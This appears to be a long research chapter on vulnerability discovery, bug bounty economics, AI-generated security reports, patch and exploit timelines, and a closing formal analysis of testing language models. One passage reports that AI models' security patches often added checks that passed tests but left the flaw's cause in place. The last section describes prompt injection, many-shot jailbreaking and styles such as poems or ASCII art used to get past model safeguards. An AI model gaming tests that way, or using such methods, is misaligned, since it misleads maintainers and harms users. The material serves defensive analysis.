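The third version of Raymond's claim, that more readers leave fewer flaws behind, now depends mostly on repair. Torvalds told Raymond that finding a problem was harder than understanding and fixing it. For many maintainers, AI has reversed this. By November 2026, Anthropic had sent 3,216 reports directly to outside maintainers, who had fixed 165 of them, or 5%. Programs that sent reports in bulk had 5–26% of them fixed, compared with 58–94% for programs that selected their reports carefully. Some of the bulk reports were recent and the programs covered different software, so careful selection may not explain the whole gap. Low repair rates also predate AI. Between 2019 and 2023, developers fixed only 26% of the reports from syzbot, an automated tester for operating system kernels, within 90 days.

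In 2025 maintainers could blame their workload on bad security reports, since only about 5% of those sent to curl, a widely used program for transferring data, were valid. A year later curl's maintainer described receiving many good reports, which also take time to handle. Zorz writes that many projects have no reliable income to pay for that time. The Apache Software Foundation, which supports hundreds of open source projects, took in about $2.4 million in 2024, less than 1% of what the Linux Foundation received.

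## What bug bounty programs show about searching by crowds

A bug bounty program pays outsiders for reporting vulnerabilities. The company that runs it publishes a scope, which lists the products people may attack, and a table of rewards. Its engineers check each report, and the company pays the first person to report each genuine flaw. In a total-effort model, these rewards give people who would otherwise free-ride a reason to search. Many companies run their programs through platforms such as HackerOne, which connect them with freelance searchers.

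The curl project's bug bounty program collected almost 600 reports in six years, and only a small fraction were valid. Stenberg (2025), who leads the project, describes in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* how seven maintainers handled the reports. They usually replied within an hour, then took from hours to several days to decide whether a report described a vulnerability, an ordinary bug or neither. If it was a vulnerability, they agreed on its severity with the reporter and worked out a patch.

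Bounty records are unusually useful for studying how people search for flaws. A CVE record shows that somebody found a flaw. A bounty program also records who found it, when, what the company paid, and who else reported it before the fix, but not how long anybody searched.

### One searcher and a growing crowd

*Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) studied the rewards paid by 35 public programs on HackerOne up to February 2016. The number of flaws found in a program grew in proportion to h^1.10, where h is the number of participants, so a program with ten times as many participants had about 12.6 times as many flaws found.

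Individuals did not keep finding flaws at that pace. Within one program, the chance of a researcher reaching a kth find fell in proportion to k^−1.85. Of the people who found one flaw, about 28% would find a second, 5% a fifth and 1.4% a tenth, for an average of about 1.8 finds each. (The paper puts the most anyone found at about 40 in one place and 400 in another, but the average is nearly the same either way.)

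Maillart and colleagues explain this with the theory of Brady and colleagues, in which each tester exposes a program to a slightly different environment. Each tester has particular skills and habits that lead them to certain flaws. Since people can't easily change how they think, a newcomer may quickly find a flaw by trying something a veteran would never have tried.

Their formula for one searcher is

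Pₖ₊₁ = βPₖ

where P₀ = 1 is the chance of a first find, P₁ is the chance of getting as far as a second, and β is a constant below 1. If β is 0.5, the searcher has a 50% chance of reaching a second find and a 25% chance of reaching a third. The expected total is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, which never exceeds two. The table shows what happens when more such people join.

| Searchers | Finds if everyone adds two new flaws | Finds if they grow as h^1.10 | Finds if the program has only 200 flaws |
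|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 20 | 25 | 19 |
| 100 | 200 | 317 | 127 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,991 | 200 |

In the last column, each searcher finds two of the 200 flaws at random, so a large crowd mostly finds the same ones. Such overlap has to happen eventually in any program that stays the same. The h^1.10 pattern comes from comparing different programs, and a company with more software has more flaws to find and probably attracts more people. The data also list only rewards, so the participant counts seem to leave out people who found nothing. If everyone counted has at least one find, the number of finds can't be smaller than the number of participants. The case for large crowds is therefore weaker than the exponent suggests.

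The formula doesn't fit the measurements well either. If β were constant and 28% of people found a second flaw, only about one in 100,000 would find a tenth, but the measured curve gives one in 70. On that curve, someone who has found nine flaws has an 82% chance of finding a tenth. The curve could equally come from a mixture of many people who find one or two flaws and a few who are much more skilled or persistent, so it doesn't show that each searcher runs out of ideas.

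People also stop searching a program because they can expect to earn more by moving to others. Within one program, total rewards grew faster than the number of finds, but not fast enough to make up for the falling chance of another find. By Maillart and colleagues' measure, the expected payoff at the tenth find in one program was about a third of the payoff at the first. Across all programs it was about 1.5 times as high, because the chance of further finds fell only as k^−1.05, where k is the number of finds.

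Discoveries in a typical program fell as t^−0.4, where t is the time since launch, so the sixteenth week produced about a third as many as the first. This could mean that flaws were becoming scarcer or that searchers were leaving. Maillart and colleagues found some evidence that searchers were leaving, since each new program launched in a month was associated with at least one fewer report to each existing program. Sridhar and Ng (2021), in *Hacking for good*, object that companies may have launched programs because existing ones were doing well. They tried to remove this effect by using publicly reported data breaches to predict when companies would join, and found no significant drop in reports to existing programs when new ones launched.

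### What higher rewards buy

Sridhar and Ng also estimated how strongly the supply of reports responds to price. Economists call this response elasticity, and an elasticity of 0.2 means that raising rewards by 10% brings in about 2% more reports. They had HackerOne's own data on private and public programs from August 2014 to January 2020, covering more than 50,000 valid reports. (Ng worked for HackerOne.)

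Sridhar and Ng found that the elasticity of valid reports with respect to rewards was only 0.1 to 0.2. A program that doubled its rewards could expect about half an extra valid report a month, compared with the median program's total of four. Programs at the 75th percentile of age received about 2.6 fewer valid reports a month than those at the 25th. They infer that money isn't the main motive for most hunters, and that small companies can therefore benefit from bounties too.

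They think they probably underestimated the elasticity because they couldn't control for severity. Severe flaws are harder to find and earn higher rewards, so a month with a high average reward may have few reports even if hunters care a lot about money. They also summarise an earlier study of HackerOne and Wooyun, a Chinese platform that has since closed. In that study, Zhao and colleagues found that programs with higher rewards received more reports, but that many programs received fewer reports over time.

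A change in Google's rewards gives better evidence. In July 2024 the company raised its maximum reward for flaws in its most sensitive products (Tier 0) from $31,337 to $101,010, while rewards for the lowest tier stayed the same. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) compares the 18 months before the change with the six months after it, using 957 bugs from 487 researchers.

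| Type of bug | Finds per month before | Finds per month after | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 0 | 0.33 | 3.33 | 7.24 |
| Reports of exceptional quality | 1.50 | 5.66 | 2.16 |
| All bugs | – | 12.9 more than before | 0.21 |

The overall elasticity is close to Sridhar and Ng's, but the Tier 0 elasticity is far higher. The Tier 0 estimate is based on about six finds before the change and 20 after, so its plausible range is 2 to 32. Researchers also found about 5.6 more high- or critical-severity bugs a month across all tiers, an increase of roughly half. The elasticity for these bugs was only 0.26 because the average payment for them roughly tripled.

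People who had taken part before the change found fewer bugs in total but more of the valuable ones. The number of newcomers barely rose, and most never found a bug, but a small group was unusually productive. Wang and colleagues suggest that some hunters report flaws they happen to come across and hardly respond to the size of the reward, while others are professionals who seek out higher rewards.

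Two complications make the exact numbers doubtful. Google launched a separate program for its cloud products in October 2024, and when cloud bugs are excluded, there was no overall increase, though the Tier 0 increase remained. Average payments also rose by 76% in two Google programs whose price lists had not changed, so the average payment, which Wang and colleagues use as the price, can change for reasons other than a new price list.

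Even so, the Tier 0 result is a reason not to treat bounty records as a measure of how many flaws are left. Hunters found six flaws in Google's most sensitive products in the 18 months before July 2024, and 20 in the six months after the reward went up. The earlier count alone could have suggested that those products had almost no flaws.

### Outsiders, employees and attackers

Browser makers publish enough records to show whether outsiders add anything to the work of their own staff. *On the Benefits of Bug Bounty Programs* (Sivagnanam, Atefi et al., 2021) examined about 21,000 security reports from Chromium, the project behind Chrome. In released versions, errors in handling the limits of a block of memory made up 43% of the flaws that Google's security staff found by hand, compared with 22% of those that outsiders found. A larger share of the outsiders' discoveries were flaws in the user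 interface.

*The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues, 2023) extended the Chromium data and added Firefox. In both browsers, outsiders and insiders reported significantly different mixes of flaws by type, severity, affected component and programming language. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the two groups complement each other. With thousands of reports, even small differences are statistically significant, and two groups with different mixes could still find many of the same individual flaws.

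Duplicate reports measure that overlap more directly. About 15% of valid Chromium reports and 21% of valid Firefox reports described a flaw that somebody else had already reported. The table separates released versions from development versions, whose users are mostly testers.

| | Flaws found again before the fix | Average time to fix | Outside reporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chromium, released | 8.6% | 81 days | 1,297 |
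| Chromium, development | 4.3% | 12 days | 198 |
| Firefox, released | 9.3% | 74 days | 413 |
| Firefox, development | 12.4% | 103 days | 285 |

Per day of exposure, people rediscovered flaws in Chromium's development versions about three times as often as flaws in its released versions, although far fewer outsiders were reporting them. The development flaws look harder to find only when the time to fix is ignored. Atefi and colleagues conclude that testers remove many easy flaws before release. The Firefox data support this less clearly, since the two daily rates are almost equal. Google's automated tools also concentrate on Chromium's development versions, so the number of outside reporters understates how much searching those versions get.

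Duplicate reports were most common in the first few days after the first report and then became much rarer, though some still came in later. That fits a mix of a few easy flaws and many more that can stay hidden for a long time. These rates cover only the weeks before a fix, so they aren't comparable with yearly estimates of how often people rediscover zero-days.

Atefi and colleagues also identified 37 flaws in Chromium and 18 in Firefox that attackers had exploited. All the exploited Chromium flaws affected released versions, compared with 79% of the flaws that outsiders reported. In Firefox, 62.5% of the exploited flaws were critical, compared with 26% of those that outsiders reported. Attackers most often targeted Firefox's XPConnect component, which rarely appeared in outsiders' reports.

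These samples are small and contain only attacks that somebody noticed. The count also depends heavily on the method, since the 2021 study's keyword search produced a count of 170 exploited flaws in Chromium alone. But the direction of the result still makes sense, because companies will pay for minor flaws in test versions, which are of little use to attackers.

### From bounty hunters to attackers

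A low number of recent finds by bounty hunters doesn't reliably show that a program is hard for attackers to break into, mainly because nobody records failed searches. Maillart and colleagues had no data on the cost of searching, so they left it out of their calculations.

Suppose two bug bounty programs each receive 20 valid reports a year, so their records could look identical, but hunters spend 2,000 hours on one and 200,000 on the other. Finding a flaw then takes an average of 100 hours in the first program and 10,000 in the second. An attacker with 1,000 hours would almost certainly find a flaw in the first but would have only about a 10% chance in the second.

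Rules and rewards also influence where hunters search. In *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty Ecosystem*, Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues asked 159 hunters to rate 54 factors and interviewed 24. Scope mattered most in choosing between programs, while rewards and the chance to learn were the main benefits of taking part. An attacker can ignore the scope and break in through a forgotten server that hunters weren't allowed to test. Legal risk also stops some hunters from reporting flaws. In a survey that Sridhar and Ng cite, nearly a quarter of HackerOne's top researchers had kept a flaw to themselves because the affected company had no policy protecting them from a lawsuit.

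Bug bounty programs usually pay nothing for duplicate reports, so hunters have a reason to avoid areas that many others are searching. An attacker loses little if someone else knows about the same flaw, as long as the maintainer doesn't. Two attackers may therefore find more of the same flaws than two hunters would.

Better pay elsewhere may draw the most capable people away from bug bounty programs. The median reward in Sridhar and Ng's data was about $370. Wang and colleagues note that exploit brokers tend to offer orders of magnitude more, though for a narrower range of flaws. Sridhar and Ng also found that financial companies received about two fewer valid reports a month than companies in most other industries. Some people may sell these companies' flaws instead of reporting them, because criminals can easily turn the flaws into money. These companies may instead have better security,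 and the data can't separate the two explanations.

Flaws found through bug bounties are useful as a rough minimum for what attackers can find. If a part-time hunter can find a flaw for a few hundred dollars, a determined attacker probably can too.

The number of bugs a crowd finds doesn't reflect the time spent on invalid reports. Public programs on HackerOne attract 3.5 times as many hackers as private, invitation-only ones, but receive about ten times as many invalid reports. Someone has to read them all, so a larger crowd can leave maintainers with less time for repairs.

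### AI-generated reports and the end of curl's bounty

curl's bounty started in April 2019 and worked well for several years. It paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, and in a typical year more than 15% of reports were valid. In 2025 the share fell below 5%. Many reports were what maintainers call AI slop, with invented functions and crashes that never happened. curl ended the rewards on January 31, 2026, hoping to remove the incentive to send them.

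The money can't have been the only cause of the rise in reports to curl. According to HackerOne's figures, other open source projects with bounties, including Ruby, Node and Rails, had seen no similar rise. Reports dropped after curl stopped paying, but it had also moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub, so it is hard to know which change was responsible. Curl returned to HackerOne on March 1, still without rewards.

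Reports resumed, and a larger share were valid than in 2025. daniel.haxx.se's *The pressure*, a post on Stenberg's blog from the first half of 2026, describes more than one report a day, about twice the rate of 2025 and four to five times that of 2024. According to daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos*, a summary of another of Stenberg's posts, the share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities recovered to about 15–16%, and nearly every report showed signs of AI. At seven reports a week, that is about one confirmed vulnerability a week. In 2025, with three or four reports a week and fewer than one in twenty valid, the project would have confirmed at most one every six weeks.

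The curl project received far more valid reports after it stopped paying for them than before. This suggests that people will do a lot of searching for free when it becomes easy enough. It doesn't show that rewards are useless, because AI models improved over the same months.

In slides for a talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) explains that better reports take longer to check, often hours or days each, while the fix is usually quick. AI is good at finding bugs but weaker at judging whether they matter for security. Duplicate reports have also become a problem because several people run the same tools, so the number of participants is now a weaker indicator of how thoroughly a crowd has searched.

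In mid-October the project was receiving about ten reports a day, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*, and thirteen confirmed vulnerabilities were awaiting publication. The project then changed its rules again. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, announced that from October 26 people should report low- and medium-severity flaws publicly on GitHub, and only high- and critical-severity ones privately. More than 90% of submissions in recent years were below high severity, so both volunteers and attackers can now see most reports before a fix exists.

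Lbath and colleagues found two bounty programs that had tried to filter reports by requiring proof, such as an input that triggers the flaw, but they found no measurement of the rule's effect. The rule should stop reports of invented crashes. It would help less with curl's current problem, because an input can prove that a bug is real without showing that it is a vulnerability. Lbath and colleagues also report that by June 2025 the AI system XBOW had submitted 1,060 reports through HackerOne, of which 130, or 12%, had led to fixes.

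New searchers still find flaws that earlier ones missed, even when the searchers are AI systems. On August 24, 2026, Stenberg wrote that Anthropic's Mythos could find nothing more in curl and that OpenAI's Codex Security listed no flaws. The security company AISLE says that within days it had found six flaws that received CVE records (*AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*, Fort, 2026).

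On November 5, Anthropic's own scanning service sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once, along with 23 ordinary bugs. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg (2026) reports that the service rated 44 of the 45 low severity and one medium. Some may not be vulnerabilities, and some may be in code added since August, but ten weeks of changes are unlikely to account for all of them.

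## Records of how fast flaws are fixed and attacked

The counting formula and Anderson's theorem both assume that a flaw disappears as soon as a defender finds it. In practice, how long a flaw stays useful to an attacker depends on four delays: how long the maintainer takes to release a fix after a report, how long the owners of affected machines take to install it, how long attackers take to build an exploit after disclosure, and how long victims take to detect the exploit.

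The PHP2Shell flaws show that even the delay from report to fix can be hard to measure. Willison (2026) quotes a timeline from the security company Wiz, which found one of them on August 19, 2026. Within two days, Wiz could run code on sites built with Drupal and WordPress, two popular website systems. It reported its findings on August 24, PHP acknowledged them on September 21, and patches came out on October 21. The fix took 58 days from that report, and nearly half of that time passed before PHP began work on a coordinated repair. But an outside audit had found one of the flaws in 2024, and the delay counted from then is about two years.

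### From report to fix

The Zero Day Initiative buys vulnerabilities from researchers, reports them to vendors and gives the vendors 120 days to fix them. In a sample of 1,417 of its advisories, Lbath and colleagues found that the median time from report to release was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. The median for the latest quarter is 148 days, but that figure covers only six weeks and 28 fixed cases.

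The median leaves out flaws that nobody has fixed, so it could have stayed steady even if vendors were falling behind the surge in reports. If a vendor fixed all 50 reported flaws one year and only 50 of 500 the next, taking 100 days for each fix, its median would be the same. The median is also just under the deadline, so it may reflect when vendors have to finish more than how long the work takes.

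Chrome's developers are faster, fixing flaws reported by outsiders in a median of 50 days from 2020 to 2023, 44 days in 2025 and 36 to 45 days in 2026. Reports that name an AI system as the finder took 16 to 26 days, perhaps because they came with better evidence or described more urgent flaws.

### Which reports get fixed

Whether maintainers fix a flaw at all seems to depend on how they receive the report. The table lists the programs that Lbath and colleagues compared and adds a recent pilot by GitHub and Microsoft. OSS-Fuzz is Google's fuzzing service for open source projects, and Project Zero is Google's team of vulnerability researchers. Big Sleep and FuzzingBrain are AI systems, and Patch the Planet is an effort by OpenAI and its partners.

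| Program | How reports arrive | Reports | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz | Through the project's own workflow | 23,907 | 71% within 90 days |
| Big Sleep | Carefully selected | 87 | 94% |
| Project Zero | Carefully selected | 376 | 93% |
| FuzzingBrain | Carefully selected | 62 | 58% |
| GitHub and Microsoft pilot | Carefully selected | 99 | 56% |
| syzbot | In bulk | 8,387 | 26% within 90 days |
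| Anthropic, after review by a security firm | In bulk | 1,871 | 25% |
| Patch the Planet | In bulk | 2,118 | 24% |
| XBOW | In bulk | 1,060 | 12% |
| Anthropic, sent directly | In bulk | 3,216 | 5% |

These programs aren't strictly comparable, because they cover different software and their reports differ in validity, severity and age. Age alone can greatly affect the share of reports fixed. If reports arrive steadily for six months and maintainers fix each one 100 days after it arrives, only about 45% will be fixed by the end.

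The fairest comparison is between OSS-Fuzz and syzbot, since both are automated testers that predate AI discovery and both figures cover 90 days. The gap is still large, at 71% for OSS-Fuzz and 26% for syzbot. But projects sign up for OSS-Fuzz, so their maintainers have already agreed to deal with its reports, while syzbot tests operating system kernels whether or not anyone has time to handle the results.

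### The cost of a finished fix

The GitHub and Microsoft pilot tried to do more of the work before contacting maintainers. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) reports that the pilot narrowed thousands of unchecked AI findings to 99 checked reports, which it sent privately to the maintainers of six open source projects. 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes the steps. A Microsoft model scanned the code, and GitHub's security staff removed duplicates. Seven Microsoft researchers then confirmed each flaw by hand and worked out a fix, which took about two days per project. By November 15, maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws and released 14 of the fixes.

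A maintainer of ImageMagick, an image-editing program in the pilot, said it used to take 30 minutes to an hour to read and understand a security report. At that rate, a thousand raw findings would take 500 to 1,000 hours to read. But the pilot had no comparison group, so nobody knows how many of the 99 flaws the maintainers would have fixed from ordinary reports.

Pesoli and colleagues use the term "bugonomics" for the economics of finding, proving and fixing flaws. They argue that candidate findings are the wrong thing to count, because a finding is worth little to a defender until it leads to a fix. In simplified form, their model is:

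Cost per fix = (finding + checking + preparing fixes + review and release) ÷ number of genuine flaws

Suppose an AI system reports 1,000 possible flaws at $10 each, and one in ten is genuine. Checking each report takes an hour, preparing a fix takes four hours, and reviewing and releasing it takes eight, all at $100 an hour. Each finished fix costs $2,300. A free AI search would save only $100 per fix. If half of the reports were genuine, the cost per fix would fall to $1,420, because people would spend far less time on false alarms.

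The maintainers' workload also depends on how much the finder does. If the finder passes on unchecked candidate flaws, the maintainers spend 22 hours per fix: ten on checking, four on preparing the fix, and eight on review and release. If the finder checks the candidates and supplies a good fix, only the eight hours of review and release remain, so the maintainers can ship almost three times as many fixes in the same time.

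AI may be able to prepare more of those fixes, but the evidence is mixed. Lbath and colleagues report that only 0.53% of the fixes from OpenAI's repair pipeline for its partners were later withdrawn, though that figure counts only the bad fixes that somebody noticed. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested two models, since overtaken by newer ones, on six complex flaws chosen to be hard. The models seldom closed every known route of attack without also changing how the program behaved. Often they blocked only some of the routes, or added checks that passed the tests but left the cause in place.

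### What happens to the backlog

Suppose a project receives 15 valid reports a month and fixes each flaw in about a month, so 15 known flaws are waiting to be fixed at any time. The project can fix at most 20 flaws a month. If better tools triple the reports to 45, the backlog grows by 25 a month and reaches 315 after a year. On average, 165 known flaws are waiting during that year, 11 times as many as before. If attackers exploit 1% of the waiting flaws each month, they exploit about 20 over the year instead of about two.

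Fixing the worst flaws first would limit the damage. If one flaw in five is severe, nine severe flaws arrive each month, and the project can still fix them all promptly. But someone has to identify the severe ones, and curl's experience suggests that AI is not yet good at this.

Like Faghani's simulation, this calculation counts a flaw as exposed only after somebody reports it. If attackers could already find these flaws, the project is better off, because it now removes 20 a month instead of 15. Exposure does rise if the tools that tripled the reports also help attackers find the same flaws, or if news of the reports leaks.

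Large companies can fall behind too. A ProPublica story in Techdirt's *bug hunting* section describes a meeting at Microsoft in May 2026, where a slide showed that Claude Mythos Preview had found 90 critical and 141 important bugs in the company's SharePoint software in April. A manager said that engineers were in "a mad dash" to catch up. That month, according to Risky Bulletin's *mythos found thousands of critical bugs*, Anthropic and its partners had confirmed more than 1,500 severe flaws in open source projects, almost 100 of which had patches.

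### From fix to installation

A fix may exist for some time before users can install it. *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026) discusses security fixes that developers have added to a project's main branch, where they prepare future versions, but not to the versions people are using. These gaps used to be very hard to find but are now very easy to find. This helps maintainers close them, but attackers can use the same method to list flaws they can still exploit.

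Organisations and users are slow to install fixes after their release. Lbath and colleagues cite evidence that a patch can take more than six months to reach 90% of a company's machines, and that organisations had fully dealt with only 26% of known exploited vulnerabilities in 2025. In data on 8.4 million vulnerable machines, half had the patch after 27 days when the software updated itself silently, and after 41 days when users had to update it.

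Silent updates help much less against attacks in the first few days. If owners had installed the patches at a steady rate, 88% of the machines with silent updates would still have been vulnerable after five days, compared with 92% of those without them.

Some suppliers are releasing updates more often. Canonical, which makes Ubuntu Linux, has moved its stable updates to a two-week cycle because AI is finding so many bugs, according to Slashdot's *AI Finds So Many Linux Bugs* (2026).

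### From disclosure to exploit

The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited. Lbath and colleagues studied flaws that CISA added within 90 days of their CVE records. The median delay between record and listing was 2 to 5 days in every year from 2022 to 2026. CISA listed 24–30% of each year's entries on or before the day of the record, with no trend over time.

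The security company Mandiant found that in 2018 and 2019, the first attack it observed on a flaw came an average of 63 days after the patch. The average fell to 5 days by 2023, and in 2025 the first attack came, on average, about 7 days before the patch. Another company, VulnCheck, found no change in the share of exploited flaws that attackers were using by the day of disclosure.

Both can be right, because the average can change a great deal while the share stays the same. Suppose attackers exploit ten flaws in a year, three 10 days before the patch and seven of them 20 days after it. The average is 11 days after the patch. If the next year they exploit three flaws 30 days before the patch and seven flaws 3 days after it, the average is about 7 days before the patch. In both years, attackers exploit 30% of the flaws before the patch. The companies also observe different attacks, and Mandiant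 counts from the patch while VulnCheck counts from disclosure.

Mandiant's negative average therefore doesn't mean that most attacks come before the patch. AI can't explain most of the fall either, because the average had already dropped to 5 days by 2023, before AI systems were finding vulnerabilities in real software.

Demonstrations suggest that attacks could become faster. Lbath and colleagues report that Mythos Preview needed only hours to turn public patches into exploits for the engines that run web pages. GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download, developed attacks on six Firefox releases using only information public when each release came out. But exploit code is not appearing in public any sooner. In 2026, it appeared a median of 5 days after the CVE record, compared with 1 to 2 days from 2020 to 2025.

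Attackers may not need to exploit flaws quickly, because an attacker who can buy a working password has little reason to build an exploit. Pesoli and colleagues cite figures from the telecoms company Verizon's 2025 report, in which attackers got in through a vulnerability in 20% of breaches, stolen or misused credentials in 22% and phishing in 16%.

### From exploit to detection

All these dates depend on somebody noticing the attack. CISA waits for reliable evidence before it lists a flaw, so its 2 to 5 days include the time taken to detect and confirm the attack. The first attack may have happened long before the CVE record. Lbath and colleagues cite an estimate that attacks using zero-days lasted 312 days on average before anyone disclosed the flaw.

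If attackers use AI to exploit more flaws quietly, the records could look unchanged for months. AI might also help defenders notice attacks sooner, but there is little evidence so far. One vendor says its system was right about 80% of the time over 120 days of use. In one test scenario, an AI system that sorted alerts missed at least 40% of those caused by attacks.

### Whether secrecy still buys time

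When several suppliers need to fix the same flaw, they often agree to an embargo, which means nobody publishes anything about the flaw before a set date. *Vulnerability Embargos Are Dead* (jericho.blog, 2026) explains that if one supplier releases its fix early, outsiders can study it and work out how to attack the other suppliers' products.

PHP's embargo failed in October 2026. Willison writes that a leak led to exploits circulating the night before the patches came out. Chainguard, which supplies security-hardened software, had already shipped the fixes, and its chief executive said reports of attacks justified this. *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (ericlbarnes, 2026) argues that those reports don't hold up and that the company should have waited. Other accounts, however, date the first attacks to October 17.

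Maintainers traditionally gave vulnerability reports special treatment because the finder offered a rare insight and kept it secret until a fix was ready. Valsorda thinks the insight and the secrecy are less valuable now that anyone can run the same AI models, and that the hard part is working out which findings are real. In Valsorda's view, outsiders whom the maintainers don't already trust can't help much with this, but the GitHub and Microsoft pilot suggests that trusted outsiders can.

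Some flaws remain difficult for most models to find, and keeping those secret still gives vendors more time to fix them. Valsorda expects freely available models to catch up with the best ones within one to three months. If so, they will often catch up before a vendor finishes a repair, which usually takes 96 to 119 days. But Lbath and colleagues put the lag at about eight months on security benchmarks, which would leave time for most repairs.

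An embargo can also fail because attackers need only a hint. *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (Madhavapeddy, 2026) describes the repair of a flaw in cohttp, a web library for the OCaml programming language. Madhavapeddy's AI agent built an exploit from a rough idea of the flaw in under a minute. Madhavapeddy then posted the fix publicly for review, and within about ten minutes a website running the software was receiving requests that matched the flaw.

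One server's log is weak evidence that the fix prompted those requests, because automated scanners constantly send similar requests to websites. Madhavapeddy cites better evidence from an older experiment, in which an agent built on GPT-4 exploited 13 of 15 known vulnerabilities when it had their public descriptions, but only one without them. Real attackers first tried to exploit a flaw in the programming tool marimo nine hours after the flaw was announced, although nobody had published an exploit.

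On an optimistic reading of the events of 2026, making flaws easier to find favours whoever can fix them and install the fixes fastest. The pessimistic reading is that attackers learn from each public fix where to look, so more fixes give them more opportunities to attack machines that haven't been updated. The records can't show which reading is right, because defenders may be keeping up or attackers may not yet be using AI widely.

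Which reading fits probably depends on who controls the updates. Google can send a Chrome fix directly to users, and Madhavapeddy notes that Google gives this priority over fixing the public code. The maintainers of an OCaml library don't control the machines that run it, so they have to publish a fix and wait for other people to install it, while attackers can start studying the fix at once.

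## Formal results on which assumptions hold for language models

A language model's attack surface includes almost anything a person can write, because the model reads the user's request, the earlier conversation, and often documents and the outputs of tools such as search engines. An attacker can therefore reach a model without interacting with it directly, for example by planting instructions in an email that an AI assistant will later read. This is called prompt injection. A jailbreak is the counterpart of a software exploit. The underlying vulnerability is harder to locate than one in ordinary software, because it lies somewhere in billions of trained numbers, and a programmer can't fix it by editing a line of code.

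A successful attack is also harder to define for a language model than for ordinary software. *Position* (2025), a paper on research into attacks on AI, points out that "harmful" output has no formal definition and that early studies relied on crude searches for particular phrases in the reply. What counts as a vulnerability in ordinary software also depends on a policy, but checking whether an outsider read a private file is much easier than checking whether an answer would help somebody build a bomb.

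### The size of the input space

Models read text as tokens, chunks that average about four characters. A prompt of 100 tokens is about a paragraph long, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 100,000¹⁰⁰, or 10⁵⁰⁰, such prompts. That number is finite, but a billion computers each trying a billion prompts a second since the Big Bang would have tried fewer than 10³⁶. Real prompts can be far longer. Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, compares the most text current models can take in at once to a full library shelf.

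Ordinary programs have enormous input spaces too. An image file of 1,000 bytes can have about 10²⁴⁰⁸ different contents, yet fuzzing makes image readers more reliable. A large input space is also compatible with the 1/t law. In Anderson's account, the law applies when testers have run many more tests than there were flaws initially but far fewer than there are possible inputs, so a larger input space only raises the upper limit on the number of tests.

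The lower end is a problem if every jailbreak prompt counts as a separate flaw. Suppose one prompt in a million is a jailbreak. Then there are 10⁴⁹⁴ flaws among prompts of 100 tokens. If each fix blocks one exact prompt, a million fixes leave the failure rate at one in a million. This is an extreme version of Anderson's million-flaw product, with an exponent g of practically 0. But if the same jailbreaks came from 200 underlying weaknesses, and each fix removed one, testing could reduce the failure rate much as it does in other software.

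### The reliability-growth conditions one by one

The assumption that a system has a finite number of flaws is reasonable only while the system stays the same. Longer prompts and new tools make new attacks on a language model possible, just as new code does in an ordinary program. Majumdar and Chavan give the example of many-shot jailbreaking, which fills a long prompt with demonstrations of the behaviour the attacker wants, so it works only on models that accept long prompts.

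The independence assumption probably fails for language models, because paraphrases of one jailbreak tend to work or fail together, and knowing one trick that works makes it easier to find others. As with stack overflows, this correlation can help either side. Attackers who find a universal jailbreak can use it for many harmful requests, while defenders who understand why it works may be able to block all of its variants.

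Neither attackers nor defenders search for flaws at random, in language models or in ordinary software. Attackers refine prompts that almost worked, and they can write in rare dialects, poems, or ASCII art, all of which Vassilev lists as ways past safeguards. In Bishop's example, an attacker who knows which half of a program has received little testing can concentrate on it. These styles resemble that half if testers mostly write plain requests.

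The assumption that flaws are removed on discovery is more doubtful for language models than for most programs. Adding a missing length check to a program blocks every input that would have exploited its absence. A model's developers may respond to a jailbreak with a filter, more safety training or tighter permissions for its tools, but a paraphrase may still get through. The fix is also hard to check because models usually choose their words partly at random. If a jailbreak still works one time in ten, a single retest will miss it 90% of the time. To be 95% confident that it works less than 1% of the time, testers need about 300 failed attempts in a row.

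Anderson's derivation also assumes that nobody reintroduces a flaw. Majumdar and Chavan call this assumption retention, and they cite evidence that further training can weaken a model's earlier safety training. Programmers sometimes undo old fixes too, but a patch to one function usually doesn't affect the others, while training can change parameters that affect all of a model's behaviour.

The 1/t law does not hold if repairs are lost, even rarely. Suppose testers have repaired 1,000 flaws, and each repair lasts a million hours on average before an update undoes it. One flaw then returns about every 1,000 hours, so in the long run the system fails about that often, whereas under the 1/t law its failure rate would keep falling.

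### When testing can cover every attack

Majumdar and Chavan prove that repeated testing can eventually protect a system against every attack on a finite list. They assume that defenders fix every attack they find, that later updates preserve the fixes, and that each round of testing has at least some fixed chance e of finding each remaining attack.

The proof takes two steps. A particular attack stays open for t rounds with probability at most (1 − e)ᵗ. With N attacks, the chance that any of them is still open is therefore at most N(1 − e)ᵗ. To cover the whole list with probability 1 − d, it is enough to test for

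log(N/d)/e rounds

where the logarithm is natural. With 1,000 attacks and a 1% chance of finding each one per round, about 990 rounds give a 95% chance of full coverage.

The logarithm makes the result look more encouraging than it is. With 10⁵⁰⁰ attacks and the same e, the formula gives only about 115,000 rounds. But e is the chance of finding each open attack in a given round, and a team that reports a million attacks per round can't have a 1% chance of finding each of 10⁵⁰⁰ attacks. On average, its chance is at most one in 10⁴⁹⁴. The team is still certain to reach full coverage eventually, but it would take impractically long unless each repair blocks a great many attacks.

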